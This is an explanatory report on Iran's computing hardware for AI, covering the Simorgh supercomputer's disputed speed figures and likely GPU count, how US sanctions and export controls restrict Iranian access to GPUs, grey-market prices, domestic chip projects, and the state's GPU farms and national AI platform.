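# Iran's computing infrastructure for AI: the Simorgh supercomputer and the scarcity of GPUs

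## Simorgh: what was built and what its figures mean

Simorgh, named after a bird in Persian myth, is a supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. The university unveiled it on 16 May 2021 as the most powerful machine in Iran. Iran's government wants the country to rank among the world's leaders in artificial intelligence (AI), but US law bars the sale to Iran of the chips that developers elsewhere use to train AI models, so it matters how much hardware Iran has assembled despite the ban. Simorgh is a good place to start because officials promoted it for AI work and gave figures for it. Almost all of these figures come from Iranian officials and state media, and at first they seem to contradict each other.

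### GPUs, petaflops and precision

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running text through it, measuring how far off its predictions are and adjusting the parameters slightly, and they repeat this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a computer can calculate each cell of the result independently. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen cores, each good at carrying out varied instructions in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first sold for drawing video games, has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. This suits grid multiplication, so developers train AI models on GPUs, most of them from the American company Nvidia.

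Engineers rate this hardware in "flops", or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A teraflops is a trillion flops, and a petaflops is a thousand teraflops.

A figure in petaflops is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which depends on how many bits are used to store each number. A double-precision number takes up 64 bits and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits, while a half-precision number takes up 16 bits and is accurate to about three. Weather simulations generally need double precision because each step feeds into the next and small rounding errors accumulate. Training a neural network tolerates much lower precision, and Nvidia's AI chips have special circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply blocks of low-precision numbers extremely fast. Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan lists a cluster with 24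 Nvidia H100 GPUs at 803 teraflops in double precision and 23,746 in half precision, about 30 times as many.

Both of those are also theoretical peaks, which assume that every circuit is busy all the time. Real programs run slower.

### What Amirkabir unveiled

Amirkabir University of Technology's High Performance Computing Research Center built Simorgh. The center dates from 2001, according to the university's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025), and Amirkabir already had two decades of practice at assembling large machines from commercially available parts. Its first machine, IT World Canada reported, ran 32 Pentium III processors in parallel, in a design that could in principle grow to more than 1,000. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that a Pentium IV cluster followed in 2002 and a system with 216 AMD Opteron cores in 2007. The same team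 built a bigger machine in 2011.

Simorgh cost 1 trillion rials, about $4.5 million, according to Motamedi (2021), in *Iran unveils its strongest domestic supercomputer*, an Al Jazeera report that drew on the state news agency IRNA. The Ministry of Information and Communications Technology (the ICT ministry) paid half, and the science ministry and the scientific division of the president's office paid the rest. By Motamedi's account, then, the state bore the whole cost, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Iran Reveals Simorgh Supercomputer, Says Another Is Imminent* put the government's share at half.

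The buyers wanted an alternative to using computers abroad. Amirkabir's president told reporters that Iranian technology companies had good products but lacked good infrastructure at home, so they rented it abroad. In remarks that HPCwire translated, Vahid Yazdanian, who ran the state's ICT research institute, said researchers also had to send their data out of the country and sometimes waited months for results.

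The most detailed official description of Simorgh is *Iran inaugurates national “Simorgh” supercomputer*, a release of 22 May 2021 from the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company that carries the ICT ministry's text. The ministry described a cloud platform based on virtualisation, software that divides physical computers into many virtual ones, which the operator can rent out separately. This is a sensible way to serve dozens of companies and laboratories with small jobs. But training one large model depends heavily on the network between GPUs, because many of them work on the same job and constantly exchange results. The ministry gave no details of Simorgh's network.

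The ministry said the room holds 42 racks (the tall cabinets that hold servers) in about 250 square metres and can expand to 84 racks in 400 square metres. The room follows the third level of TIA-942, an American standard for data centres that covers areas such as backup power and cooling. None of these figures measures computing speed. HPCwire reported that the machine would double its capacity by growing to 84 racks within two months, but this seems to be a misreading, because the ministry tied the 84 racks to a later expansion with no date.

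The ministry's only description of the hardware was that Simorgh used the "latest generation of GPUs". IRNA acknowledged that some of the hardware came from abroad but did not say what it was or where it came from. Data Center Dynamics thought it could make out power equipment from the French company Schneider in the blurry press photographs. Both it and HPCwire inferred, without documents to show it, that the processors had reached Iran through the black market or, according to HPCwire, possibly through a trading partner such as China.

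### The conflicting speeds

Reports of the launch put Simorgh's speed anywhere from 0.5 to 30 petaflops. Listing each figure with its date and numerical precision clears up most of the confusion.

| Speed (petaflops) | Precision | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.56 | Double | The machine on launch day |
| 1 | Double | A promise for about July 2021, the end of the "first phase" |
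| 30 | Half | The same promised machine, doing AI arithmetic |
| 5 | Double (implied) | What the existing room could support after more purchases |
| 10 | Double (implied) | What an expanded room could support, with no date |

Only the top row describes installed hardware. The ministry called one petaflops the "current" processing power, but said in the same sentence that the machine was starting at 500 teraflops and would need two more months to reach the higher figure. The 30 petaflops figure also overstates what was running at launch. If half-precision speed is proportional to the number of cards, Simorgh's AI speed at launch was more like 15 to 17 petaflops.

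An Amirkabir University of Technology account of the ceremony quotes the machine's manager as saying that it "can support" 5 petaflops, expandable to 10. These larger figures refer to how much computing the floor space, power and cooling can support, but a reader could easily take them for the computer's speed.

There was no public confirmation that the one-petaflops phase was finished. In October 2021, three months after the deadline, Iran Times (2021) was still describing Simorgh's claimed capacity "at completion", although it relied on coverage from May and may not have asked about progress since then. The centre's own page from October 2025 gives no petaflops figure.

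Accounts also differ on how big a step Simorgh was. Data Center Dynamics reported an Iranian claim that it was 100 times more powerful than the country's previous supercomputers, and *Iran unveils its new supercomputer* (Kogosowski, 2021) repeated the claim a few days after the launch. The ICT ministry said it was about 12 times as powerful as the 2011 machine. The ministry's figure is much more believable, because the ministry had paid for half of the computer and had every reason to exaggerate, yet gave the lower number. If it was counting Simorgh at a full petaflops, the 2011 machine would have run at roughly 83 teraflops, and Simorgh would have been about six times as fast on launch day.

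The hundredfold figure for Simorgh is probably a mix-up. At the same event, the ICT minister announced a successor, Maryam, which was to have 100 times Simorgh's capacity. Data Center Dynamics applied the hundredfold increase to Simorgh and did not mention Maryam, which suggests that the figure was attached to the wrong machine in translation. This is a guess, and an official may have made the claim about Simorgh.

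### How many GPUs?

Amirkabir has published no inventory of Simorgh, so the number and model of its GPUs are unknown. The following estimate is inferred from the two speeds the ministry gave and Nvidia's ratings for its chips.

The ministry promised 30 petaflops at half precision and 1 at double precision, a ratio of 30 to 1. This ratio varies between GPU models. In May 2021, an Iranian buyer might plausibly have found two generations of Nvidia data-centre GPU, the V100 of 2017 and the A100 of 2020. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 teraflops at half precision and 7.8 at double, a ratio of 16 to 1, and the A100 at 312 and 9.7, a ratio of 32 to 1.

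Dividing the promised speeds by the ratings gives a card count, and the two precisions ought to agree on it:

- With V100s, reaching 1 petaflops at double precision takes about 128 cards, while reaching 30 at half precision takes 240. One machine can't have both numbers of cards.
- With A100s, the answers are about 103 and 96.

So the ministry's figures fit a machine with roughly 100 A100s, of which somewhere between 50 and 60 would have been running at the launch. The A100 was also Nvidia's newest data-centre chip at the time, in line with the "latest generation" remark. (The H100 has a ratio close to 30 as well, but Nvidia did not announce it until 2022.)

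A cluster at Southern Methodist University in Texas provides a check on the method. SMU's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* describes it as having 160 A100 GPUs and a rating of 1,644 teraflops, or about 10 per card. At 9.7 teraflops each, the GPUs account for 1,552, and the cluster's 40 CPUs would supply the remaining 92 or so. At the same ratio, a one-petaflops machine would have just under 100 cards.

The estimate could be wrong for several reasons. The ministry's figures are round numbers. Amirkabir may have mixed A100s with older or cheaper cards, and ordinary processors may have contributed more to the double-precision total than they do in Texas. Officials may also have calculated the 30 petaflops from planned purchases rather than installed cards. A hundred A100s are also hard to reconcile with 42 racks, because at the usual eight per server they would fill 13 servers, which need only a handful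 of racks. Presumably the other racks held storage and ordinary servers, or stood empty. The university account gives Simorgh "the capacity of 42 racks", which could describe a room where most of the equipment had yet to be installed.

### Simorgh against other machines

The TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is published twice a year and orders machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a double-precision test. Owners submit their own results. No entry for Simorgh is known, probably because an operator with sanctioned chips has little to gain from describing them to an international list. Simorgh was also probably too small. TOP500's *Athena* lists 5.05 petaflops for a Polish machine installed in 2021 with 384 A100s, or about 13 teraflops per card. (This exceeds the A100's ordinary double-precision rating of 9.7 teraflops because Linpack can use the tensor cores, which double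 that rating.) At that speed per card, a hundred A100s would reach about 1.3 petaflops, below the roughly 1.5 needed for last place on the June 2021 list.

There is no independent measurement of Simorgh's speed, either from a Linpack result or an outside inspection. Data Center Dynamics noted this at the launch, and none has been published since.

IRNA suggested that at 10 petaflops Simorgh would join some of the most powerful computers in the world. According to Tom's Hardware, the fastest in 2021 were Japan's Fugaku, at 415.5 petaflops, and the United States' Summit, at 148.6. Simorgh's promised 1 petaflops was about 0.24 percent of Fugaku's speed, and 10 petaflops, a target with no date, would have been about 2.4 percent. These percentages slightly favor Simorgh because they compare its theoretical peak with Fugaku's measured performance.

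The gap has since widened. El Capitan, a US government machine in California that has headed recent lists, has measured 1,742 petaflops, so one petaflops is about 0.06 percent of the leading machine's performance. Closer to Iran, TOP500 ranked a machine at the Saudi company Tahakom 51st in June 2026, with 48.83 petaflops. For AI, the small cluster in Kazakhstan may be a more useful comparison. Its 24 H100s, which fit in three servers, provide about four-fifths of the total performance the ICT ministry promised for Simorgh's first phase, at either precision.

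### The centre since 2021

A small number of newer cards can now replace the entire original machine. On 27 October 2025 Amirkabir University of Technology stated that its computing centre was the only public provider of Nvidia H200 GPUs in Iran. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and Nvidia rates it at about 989 teraflops in half precision, a little over three times the A100. About 30 of them would match the original machine's 30 petaflops from 2021. The university did not say how many it had. A single eight-card server would be enough to make its claim true, and would provide about 8 petaflops in half precision.

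"Public" could mean that the centre is the only one that rents H200s to outside customers, or that it is the only state institution that does. Either way, a private company or a military body might own some for its own use. If the claim is accurate, restricted chips were still reaching Iran after the United States tightened its rules on advanced AI chips in 2022, because the H200 went on sale well after that.

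The university also said that the centre held 60 percent of the Iranian market for high-performance computing services, including AI. It credited the figure to official statistics from the vice-presidency for science, the division of the president's office that helped pay for Simorgh. A market share doesn't measure the size of the market, and 60 percent of a small one could be a few hundred cards or far fewer. The figure also leaves out any organisation that runs its own hardware and doesn't sell time on it. It does suggest that a large part of Iran's companies and researchers depended on one building in central Tehran.

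What happened to that building in the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran is unclear. Hearst's *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* names several universities that were attacked, including Sharif University of Technology, where a strike damaged an AI centre, but it doesn't name Amirkabir. Amirkabir is also not among the four universities and one medical institute whose rebuilding officials arranged to fund, according to Iran Daily's *War-damaged universities, Pasteur Institute to be rebuilt via tax credits, official says*. It therefore probably avoided severe damage. It may still have had lesser damage, because the science ministry counted 44 damaged scientific centres, far more than the press named, according to Lorestan University's *New Estimate of War Damage to Universities* (2026).

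Amirkabir signed a statement protesting the attacks, issued by a group of five Iranian universities of technology called UT5. It signed as a member of the group, so its signature does not indicate that its own campus was bombed. Its researchers were announcing results again by late July, when Press TV's *Iran develops indigenous smart system that boosts oil recovery by 59%* (2026) described their software for managing oil production. It is not publicly known whether the computing centre still has power, customers and working H200s.

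## How sanctions and export controls restrict Iran's access to GPUs

US law forbids selling Iran almost any chip useful for AI, including the H200 GPUs that Amirkabir University of Technology advertised in October 2025. The ban comes from several sets of rules written for different purposes over three decades. The best known, the chip export controls that began in October 2022, probably matter less to Iran than the older rules.

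### The embargo

The US Treasury has run a general embargo on Iran since 1995. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* prohibit anyone from exporting, selling or supplying "any goods, technology, or services" to Iran from the United States, and prohibit American people and companies from doing so from anywhere else. The ban has no performance threshold, so in principle it covers an ordinary gaming card as much as an Nvidia H200.

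The embargo also covers indirect sales. An American company breaks the law if it sells to a foreign middleman and has reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. Americans also may not approve, finance or guarantee a foreigner's deal that they could not lawfully make themselves.

The Commerce Department has its own licensing rules on top of this. Under the eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, it considers applications for humanitarian goods and aviation safety case by case and generally denies the rest, and exporters to Iran cannot use any of the standing exemptions available for other countries. The two systems are linked. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran export controls* explains, an exporter with Treasury approval usually needs no second licence from Commerce, but one who ships without it has broken both departments' rules. (The bureau is the part of Commerce that handles export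 controls.)

### Foreign sellers and foreign-made chips

Nvidia designs its GPUs in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. A card can therefore travel from Taiwan to a distributor in a third country and on to Tehran without entering the United States. If the distributor is not American, much of the embargo does not apply to the shipment to Tehran. The Treasury's rule on re-export by foreigners covers only goods first exported from the United States. It also exempts American parts built into a foreign product if they make up less than 10 percent of its value.

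The Commerce Department has a similar threshold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product bound for most countries is outside US control if controlled American parts make up 25 percent or less of its value. For Iran and a few other countries, the limit is 10 percent. If a computer bound for Iran exceeds a certain speed, any amount of controlled American chips brings it under US law.

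The American share of a chip made in Taiwan can be disputed, so the Commerce Department also uses the foreign direct product rule. This rule treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule covers almost any modern GPU, whoever designed it.

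The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on Iran in February 2023 because Russia was using Iranian drones in Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Measures Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2023). Congress then ordered a wider version, which took effect in July 2024. According to the bureau's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024), the earlier version already covered electronics and computers, and the new one added lasers, marine equipment and aerospace. The wider list therefore made little difference to GPUs. Two other changes were more relevant. The rule now requires a licence to transfer such goods from one owner to another inside Iran, and it also applies when the seller knows that the Iranian government is a party to the deal. It exempts shipments from a list of countries, largely US allies with their own controls.

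The rule has few gaps on paper, but its effect depends on what the seller knew and whether American officials can penalize the seller. A small trading company with no assets or customers in the United States may face little risk.

### Sanctions on named universities

Governments also sanction particular Iranian organisations by name. *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that Sharif University of Technology is under sanctions for its links to the Revolutionary Guards and the defence ministry in missile and other military work. The study lists Amirkabir among Iran's leading AI universities and mentions no sanctions on it, but this is weak evidence that Amirkabir is not under sanctions, because the study did not survey sanctions lists.

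Adding Amirkabir University to the US Treasury's sanctions list would change little about its ability to buy American chips. Treasury regulations already block the property of the Iranian government and of any entity that meets their definition of the government, whether or not it is named on a published list. Amirkabir very likely meets that definition because it is a public university. A listing would mostly warn off foreign banks, suppliers and research partners.

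### What the chip export controls added

The October 2022 rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and most of the states that border Iran. Neither rule changed much for Iran itself, because selling it an A100 was already illegal, but after the 2023 revision a dealer in Dubai who wanted a large stock of A100s needed a supplier with an American licence.

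In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Recorded Future described the restrictions as designed to curtail sales to sanctioned countries like Iran. If so, they could only have worked indirectly, by making it harder for resellers elsewhere to build up stock. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed it from the regulations, states that it was never enforced.

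That 2026 document contains the rules now in force, which took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, they restore the country-based licence requirements that preceded the Diffusion Rule and extend them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. US-headquartered companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

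The embargo has been the main restriction on Iran's access to GPUs, and the chip controls have mattered mainly by tightening supply in places where someone might resell to Iran. How much they tightened it is unknown, because there is no public series of Iranian GPU prices from before and after October 2023. One provision of the November 2026 rule, on renting, could affect Iran more directly.

### The loss of cloud services

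A developer outside Iran who needs a hundred GPUs for two weeks rents them rather than buying them. At an assumed $5 per card per hour, renting a hundred H200s for that time would cost about $168,000, while buying them would cost millions of dollars. Renting especially suits universities and small companies, because their need for computing comes in bursts.

Iranian developers can no longer rent GPUs from the largest cloud providers. *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, a December 2025 article in the Emirati newspaper The National, reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are all blocked for Iran. The US embargo covers services as well as goods, so American companies cannot rent or sell GPUs to Iran.

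The embargo's ban on services binds Americans, so it is harder to apply to a data centre owned by, for example, a Malaysian company. The November 2026 rule restricts such companies' access to hardware. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but Iran is also under an arms embargo. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep such customers. The rule probably does not cover small rentals, which might include an Iranian laboratory renting eight GPUs for a weekend. The general embargo would still deter many providers, and paying a foreign company from Iran is difficult.

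The exceptions to the embargo are meant for communication. Americans may send information and published materials to Iran, and a general licence (a standing permission that needs no application) allows certain software and services for personal communication over the internet. Some companies have obtained individual licences. GitHub, the website where programmers share code, was unavailable in Iran from 2019 until it obtained one from the Treasury in 2021, according to Recorded Future. The Commerce Department's rules also exclude software that anyone can freely download, which probably covers most open-weight AI models. Iranian developers can therefore get much of the software for AI fairly easily, and their difficulty is mainly in getting the hardware to run it.

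### What still arrives, and at what price

The National reported that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs from grey-market resellers, who operate outside the manufacturer's own sales channels. The newspaper did not name a buyer or a chip model, so the figure is best read as a rough multiple that people in the trade quote.

Such a markup would reduce the number of H200s that Simorgh's 2021 budget of about $4.5 million could buy. The calculation assumes a world price of $35,000 per H200 because Nvidia publishes no list price. The middle row uses a real purchase from another restricted market. Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese institution on a US blacklist, paid about $123,000 for two H200s in October 2026, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026).

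| Price per H200 | Cards for $4.5 million | Combined half-precision peak (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 (assumed world price) | 128 | 127 |
| $61,500 (the Chinese purchase) | 73 | 72 |
| $105,000 (three times the assumed price) | 42 | 42 |

The whole budget here goes on cards. A real project would get fewer because it would also have to pay for servers, networking and electricity. A different world price would change the counts but not the ratio between the top and bottom rows. Even at triple the price, the budget would buy more AI computing than the 30 petaflops the ICT ministry promised for Simorgh. Chips improve quickly enough that a buyer paying a heavy markup can still make progress, but other countries get the same improvement without the markup.

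The price also excludes the cost of operating without manufacturer support. A grey-market buyer generally cannot return a faulty card under warranty or have the manufacturer's engineers diagnose it. Data-centre GPUs often come eight to a board, and one failure may leave the other seven idle until the operator finds a replacement part. A sensible operator would therefore keep a few spare cards, at $105,000 each.

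When supply is irregular, a centre that buys whatever GPUs are available, a few at a time, will get less computing power from them than their combined peak suggests. GPUs that train one model together usually take equal shares of the work and wait for each other at every step, so the slowest card sets the pace. Eight H200s have a combined peak of about 7.9 petaflops at half precision. If an operator adds eight A100s and divides the work equally, all sixteen cards run at the A100's pace, which gives about 5 petaflops, less than the H200s alone. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the older cards less work or using them for separate jobs.

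Public sources show only small numbers of GPUs. The University of Qom's *High Performance and Cloud Computing Center @ UQ* advertises a service with two Nvidia A40s, a model from 2020. A laboratory at Amirkabir University of Technology offers its members a discount on the computing centre's A100s, which is consistent with the estimate that Simorgh's builders used A100s.

No US prosecution over AI chips bound for Iran is publicly known. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five Justice Department cases with 14 defendants in total, all concerning China. The amounts are far larger than anything known in Iran. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). The department's *Three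 Charged with Conspiring* (2026) describes another case, against three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. One pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, one has pleaded not guilty and one is at large.

Iran may also benefit from Nvidia chips it never possesses. On 3 December 2026, Trafalis (2026) relayed in HuffPost Greece a CNBC report that Nvidia chips had helped train the AI system of a Chinese satellite sold to Iran. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) connected Nvidia's technology with Iranian attacks on US bases. If the reports are right, the AI system was trained before Iran bought the satellite, so they are not evidence of GPUs in Iran.

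### Chinese chips as a substitute

There is no public record of Chinese AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic, a category that includes GPUs) being sold to Iran. China would be the obvious supplier because it makes its own accelerators, of which Huawei's are the best known. Recorded Future's account of relations between the two countries covers Chinese surveillance technology, a 25-year partnership agreement from 2021 that mentions AI, and an award for an Iranian server maker at a Chinese trade fair in 2024, but no shipment of AI chips.

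Chinese companies could quietly sell chips to Iran, but they have reasons to hesitate. The foreign direct product rule applies to Chinese chips made with American tools, so a seller with business outside China would risk further American penalties. Supply is also a problem. Northwestern Polytechnical University has close ties to the Chinese military and strong political reasons to buy Chinese chips, but it still bought Nvidia H200s, which suggests that Chinese alternatives are either scarce or less useful, at least for some work.

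### Making chips at home

Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice-president for science, announced the Sahand National Project in December 2024 as a first step toward making AI chips in Iran. According to Iranian media cited by Recorded Future, the project is meant to produce wafers of 99.9999999 percent pure silicon. In satellite images, Recorded Future found a two-million-square-foot building site next to a silica plant in Sahand, in north-western Iran. The latest images are from May 2024, seven months before the announcement, so the building may have been intended for something else, such as making glass.

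Silicon of that purity would be a real industrial achievement, but it is only the raw material. A manufacturer must melt it, grow it into a single crystal, and slice and polish the crystal into wafers. A chip factory then builds billions of transistors on each wafer in hundreds of steps over several months. TSMC made the A100 with a process it calls 7-nanometre and the H200 with a finer one, and only a handful of companies can do either. Another plant then joins the finished chip to stacks of very fast memory, which few companies can make. Iran has shown no factory capable of any of these later stages at anything near the necessary level. Iranian media nevertheless linked the silicon project to a GPU data centre due to open in "early 2025", a few weeks after the announcement, though any GPUs in it would have had to come from abroad.

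A project page from Amirkabir University's digital systems laboratory, dated 28 December 2025, describes the "design and fabrication" of a GPU for gaming and AI. A university can design a simple GPU and test the design on reprogrammable chips without a factory. Fabrication is the difficult part, because a foreign manufacturer that used American tools to make the chip for Iran would need a US licence that it would almost certainly not get. The November 2026 rule makes fabrication harder still, because factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip and have fewer ways to show otherwise. The most likely product is a small chip made on an old process, which would be useful for teaching engineers but could not replace even one A100.

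### Do the controls work?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that Iran "can smuggle small batches of legacy chips" but will never come close to matching Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Those countries are buying systems based on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, directly from the United States. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told the newspaper that smuggled chips and second-tier solutions leave Iranian projects "far behind the global pace".

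Amirkabir's H200s count against the "legacy" part of Soliman's argument. When the university advertised them, they were only one generation behind the latest chips, and they had reached Tehran even though the United States restricted chips of that class even for China. A critic of the controls could reasonably say that if a public university can advertise such chips on its website, less conspicuous buyers may have more.

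The "small batches" claim is more plausible, since a single server could account for Amirkabir's advertisement. Money also limits how many H200s Iran could have. The National reported that $115 million had been earmarked for AI in Iran, after early talk of $20 billion. If the government had spent all $115 million on H200s at $105,000 each, it would have bought about 1,100. By comparison, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that 2,107 servers counted by the company's own staff had in fact gone to China. At eight GPUs per server, that would be nearly 17,000 GPUs. Iran's military could have a separate budget, and the lack of American prosecutions might mean only that investigators have concentrated on China. But thousands of GPUs in one place would need a large building and a lot of electricity, and nobody has publicly identified such a site in Iran.

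## Other national projects: GPU farms, the AI platform and the 2026 strike

Simgorgh is one of several publicly funded machines in Iran, and since 2021 the government has promised much larger ones. Officials usually announce an opening date but not the number of GPUs, so it is hard to tell how much hardware the government has delivered. Isfahan University of Technology, in central Iran, is an exception because it publishes a list of its equipment.

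### The Isfahan centre

In 2009 Iran opened a national network of computing centres for universities and industry, with support from the vice-presidency for science. Isfahan's part of the network became the Sheikh Bahai National High Performance Computing Center (NHPCC). NHPCC lists two systems. It rates Rakhsh at more than 2 petaflops and Panthera, a cluster of 84 servers with 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs, at 2.24 petaflops.

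Panthera's claimed speed is about four times Simorgh's at launch, but the two figures probably use different precisions. The centre doesn't state which precision it used. At half precision, Nvidia rates each V100 at 125 teraflops, so Panthera's 16 cards supply 2 petaflops, nearly all of the claimed figure. At double precision, the same cards supply about 0.125 petaflops. The ordinary processors might bring Panthera's total to 0.2 petaflops, less than half of Simorgh's 0.56.

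Rakhsh's figure seems to count the same GPUs again. The centre lists 96,256 graphics cores for Rakhsh. Sixteen V100s would account for 81,920 of them, and 32 of Nvidia's data-centre cards from around 2010, at 448 cores each, would account for exactly the other 14,336. The centre has 32 Intel servers of about that age. If the V100s were counted twice, Isfahan has a total of 16 reasonably modern GPUs and about 2 petaflops of half-precision computing, rather than 4.

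Panthera's network is also slow for AI. The centre describes it as "gigabit", which normally means one billion bits a second. At that speed, servers training a model with a billion parameters would need about 16 seconds to send one full set of corrections at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 0.4 seconds on Rakhsh's 40-gigabit network. GPUs inside the same server don't need the network to exchange data, so Panthera is better suited to many small jobs than to one large one.

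The centre rents out a V100 for 160,000 rials an hour, according to NHPCC's *Pricing* (2025), and gives academics at least 30 percent off. At the exchange rate the state news agency IRNA used in June 2026, the full price is about nine US cents, though the rial was worth more in 2025. The price is so low that the state must be subsidising it, and users probably have to wait for access because GPUs are scarce. The price list also includes two newer Nvidia cards, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 4090, but leaves their prices blank, so they may not have been available yet.

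### What became of Maryam

The successor that the ICT minister announced at Simorgh's launch was to be named after Maryam Mirzakhani, the Iranian mathematician who was the first woman to win the Fields Medal. Later in 2021, Ehsan Aryanian of the state's ICT Research Institute said early work had begun, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Iran says it has started work on its next supercomputer Maryam*. The institute still had to assess proposals and choose partners, so the early work was probably planning.

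Data Center Dynamics calculated that a machine 100 times as powerful as Simorgh would run at 56 to 100 petaflops. At 100 petaflops, it would have been among the ten fastest computers in the world in 2021. A machine in that range would have needed roughly 5,800 to 10,300 A100s, at 9.7 teraflops each in double precision. Simorgh probably had about 100 at most. At Simorgh's cost per promised petaflops, a 100-petaflop machine would have cost $450 million.

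Tom's Hardware noted in 2021 that Maryam had no firm deployment date. No contract, site or launch is publicly known, and the state's later announcements are about GPU farms. The project has probably lapsed, though nobody seems to have publicly cancelled it.

### The GPU farms, promise by promise

"GPU farm" is the Iranian government's name for a data centre filled with GPUs that universities and companies share. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, announced plans for the first in December 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* gave the deadline as 2025 and said it was unclear which GPUs Iran could use. TV BRICS's *Iran plans to launch the country's first GPU-based data centre* gave the deadline as the Iranian year 1404, which ran from March 2025 to March 2026, so the plan allowed more time than "2025" suggests.

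By February 2025 the plan had grown from one farm to three, with much earlier opening dates. Mojtaba Alizadeh, an assistant to Afshin, said that the first would open at a university in May and that all three would be running by June, according to *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025), by the Iranian news agency ANA. He said they would be in Tehran, on Kish Island in the Persian Gulf and in "other provinces". The Kish farm would be one of the best equipped and would serve only the oil industry.

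When Afshin unveiled the national AI platform in March 2025, his office said a "robust" GPU farm had made it possible, although the first farm was not due for another two months. The claim appears in *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, published by CISTC, the vice-presidency's centre for international cooperation. One explanation is that the developers had a modest set of GPUs at Sharif University of Technology, while Alizadeh was talking about larger sites for outside users.

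There is better evidence that the state bought GPUs than that it opened the farms. In spring 2025 Afshin told members of parliament that his office had spent a significant part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year that ended that March, according to CISTC's *VP* (2025). This claim is somewhat more credible than one made at a launch, because members of parliament could ask where the money had gone. But "significant" could mean almost any sum, and the vice-presidency did not publish how many GPUs it bought.

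In August 2025, after the May and June dates had passed, Afshin said the equipment was ready and his office was trying to start "all GPUs in early October", as quoted in ANA's *VP* (2025). Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported the same remarks with a slightly earlier date. Both dates are probably translations of the beginning of Mehr, an Iranian month that starts on 23 September. Afshin also warned that "the country's circumstances", presumably the twelve-day war with Israel that June, might cause a short delay.

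His August remarks suggest that the state had GPUs that were not yet running. This is normal because a data centre also needs power connections, cooling and fast networking, any of which can arrive months after the cards. Statements about procurement should therefore not be read as statements about working capacity.

It is unclear whether the farms, including the one on Kish, opened that autumn. The vice-presidency has not published GPU counts or speeds for any of them, so their capacity cannot be added to the figures for Simorgh and Isfahan.

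### The national AI platform

The national AI platform was meant to put these GPUs to use. It is a collection of AI models, software tools and applications that runs on hardware inside Iran, so Iranian companies can send requests to domestic servers instead of foreign ones. Sharif University developed it with the vice-presidency and nearly 100 researchers, according to *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025), a report by Iran International, a London broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. Afshin presented the prototype on 15 March 2025, after the developers showed a demonstration version to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in January.

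Sharif's own data centre hosted the platform. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* calls it the primary hub for the country's AI services, supporting thousands of systems and research projects. That description seems overstated, since the platform was still a prototype a year earlier, and some of the "thousands" may have been ordinary websites and databases.

The developers designed the platform to keep working when Iran loses its connection to the global internet, which has happened repeatedly, often because the government cut the connection during unrest. Users in Iran then cannot reach chatbots hosted abroad, but they can still reach servers in Tehran through the National Information Network, a domestic system that connects Iranian users to Iranian sites. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute involved in the project, said that the platform used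 no foreign services and that a cut would not affect it. A European Union report cited by Iran International criticised the network for making censorship easier.

This independence applies only to operating the platform. A platform can run for years without the internet, but the GPUs came from abroad, and replacements for failed cards would have to as well.

In spring 2025 Afshin said that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had connected to the platform. His office also described 38 companies as supporters of the project, but these could include firms that wrote software for it and never used its GPUs. Neither number measures how much computing anyone received, since all 12 universities could be sharing one server.

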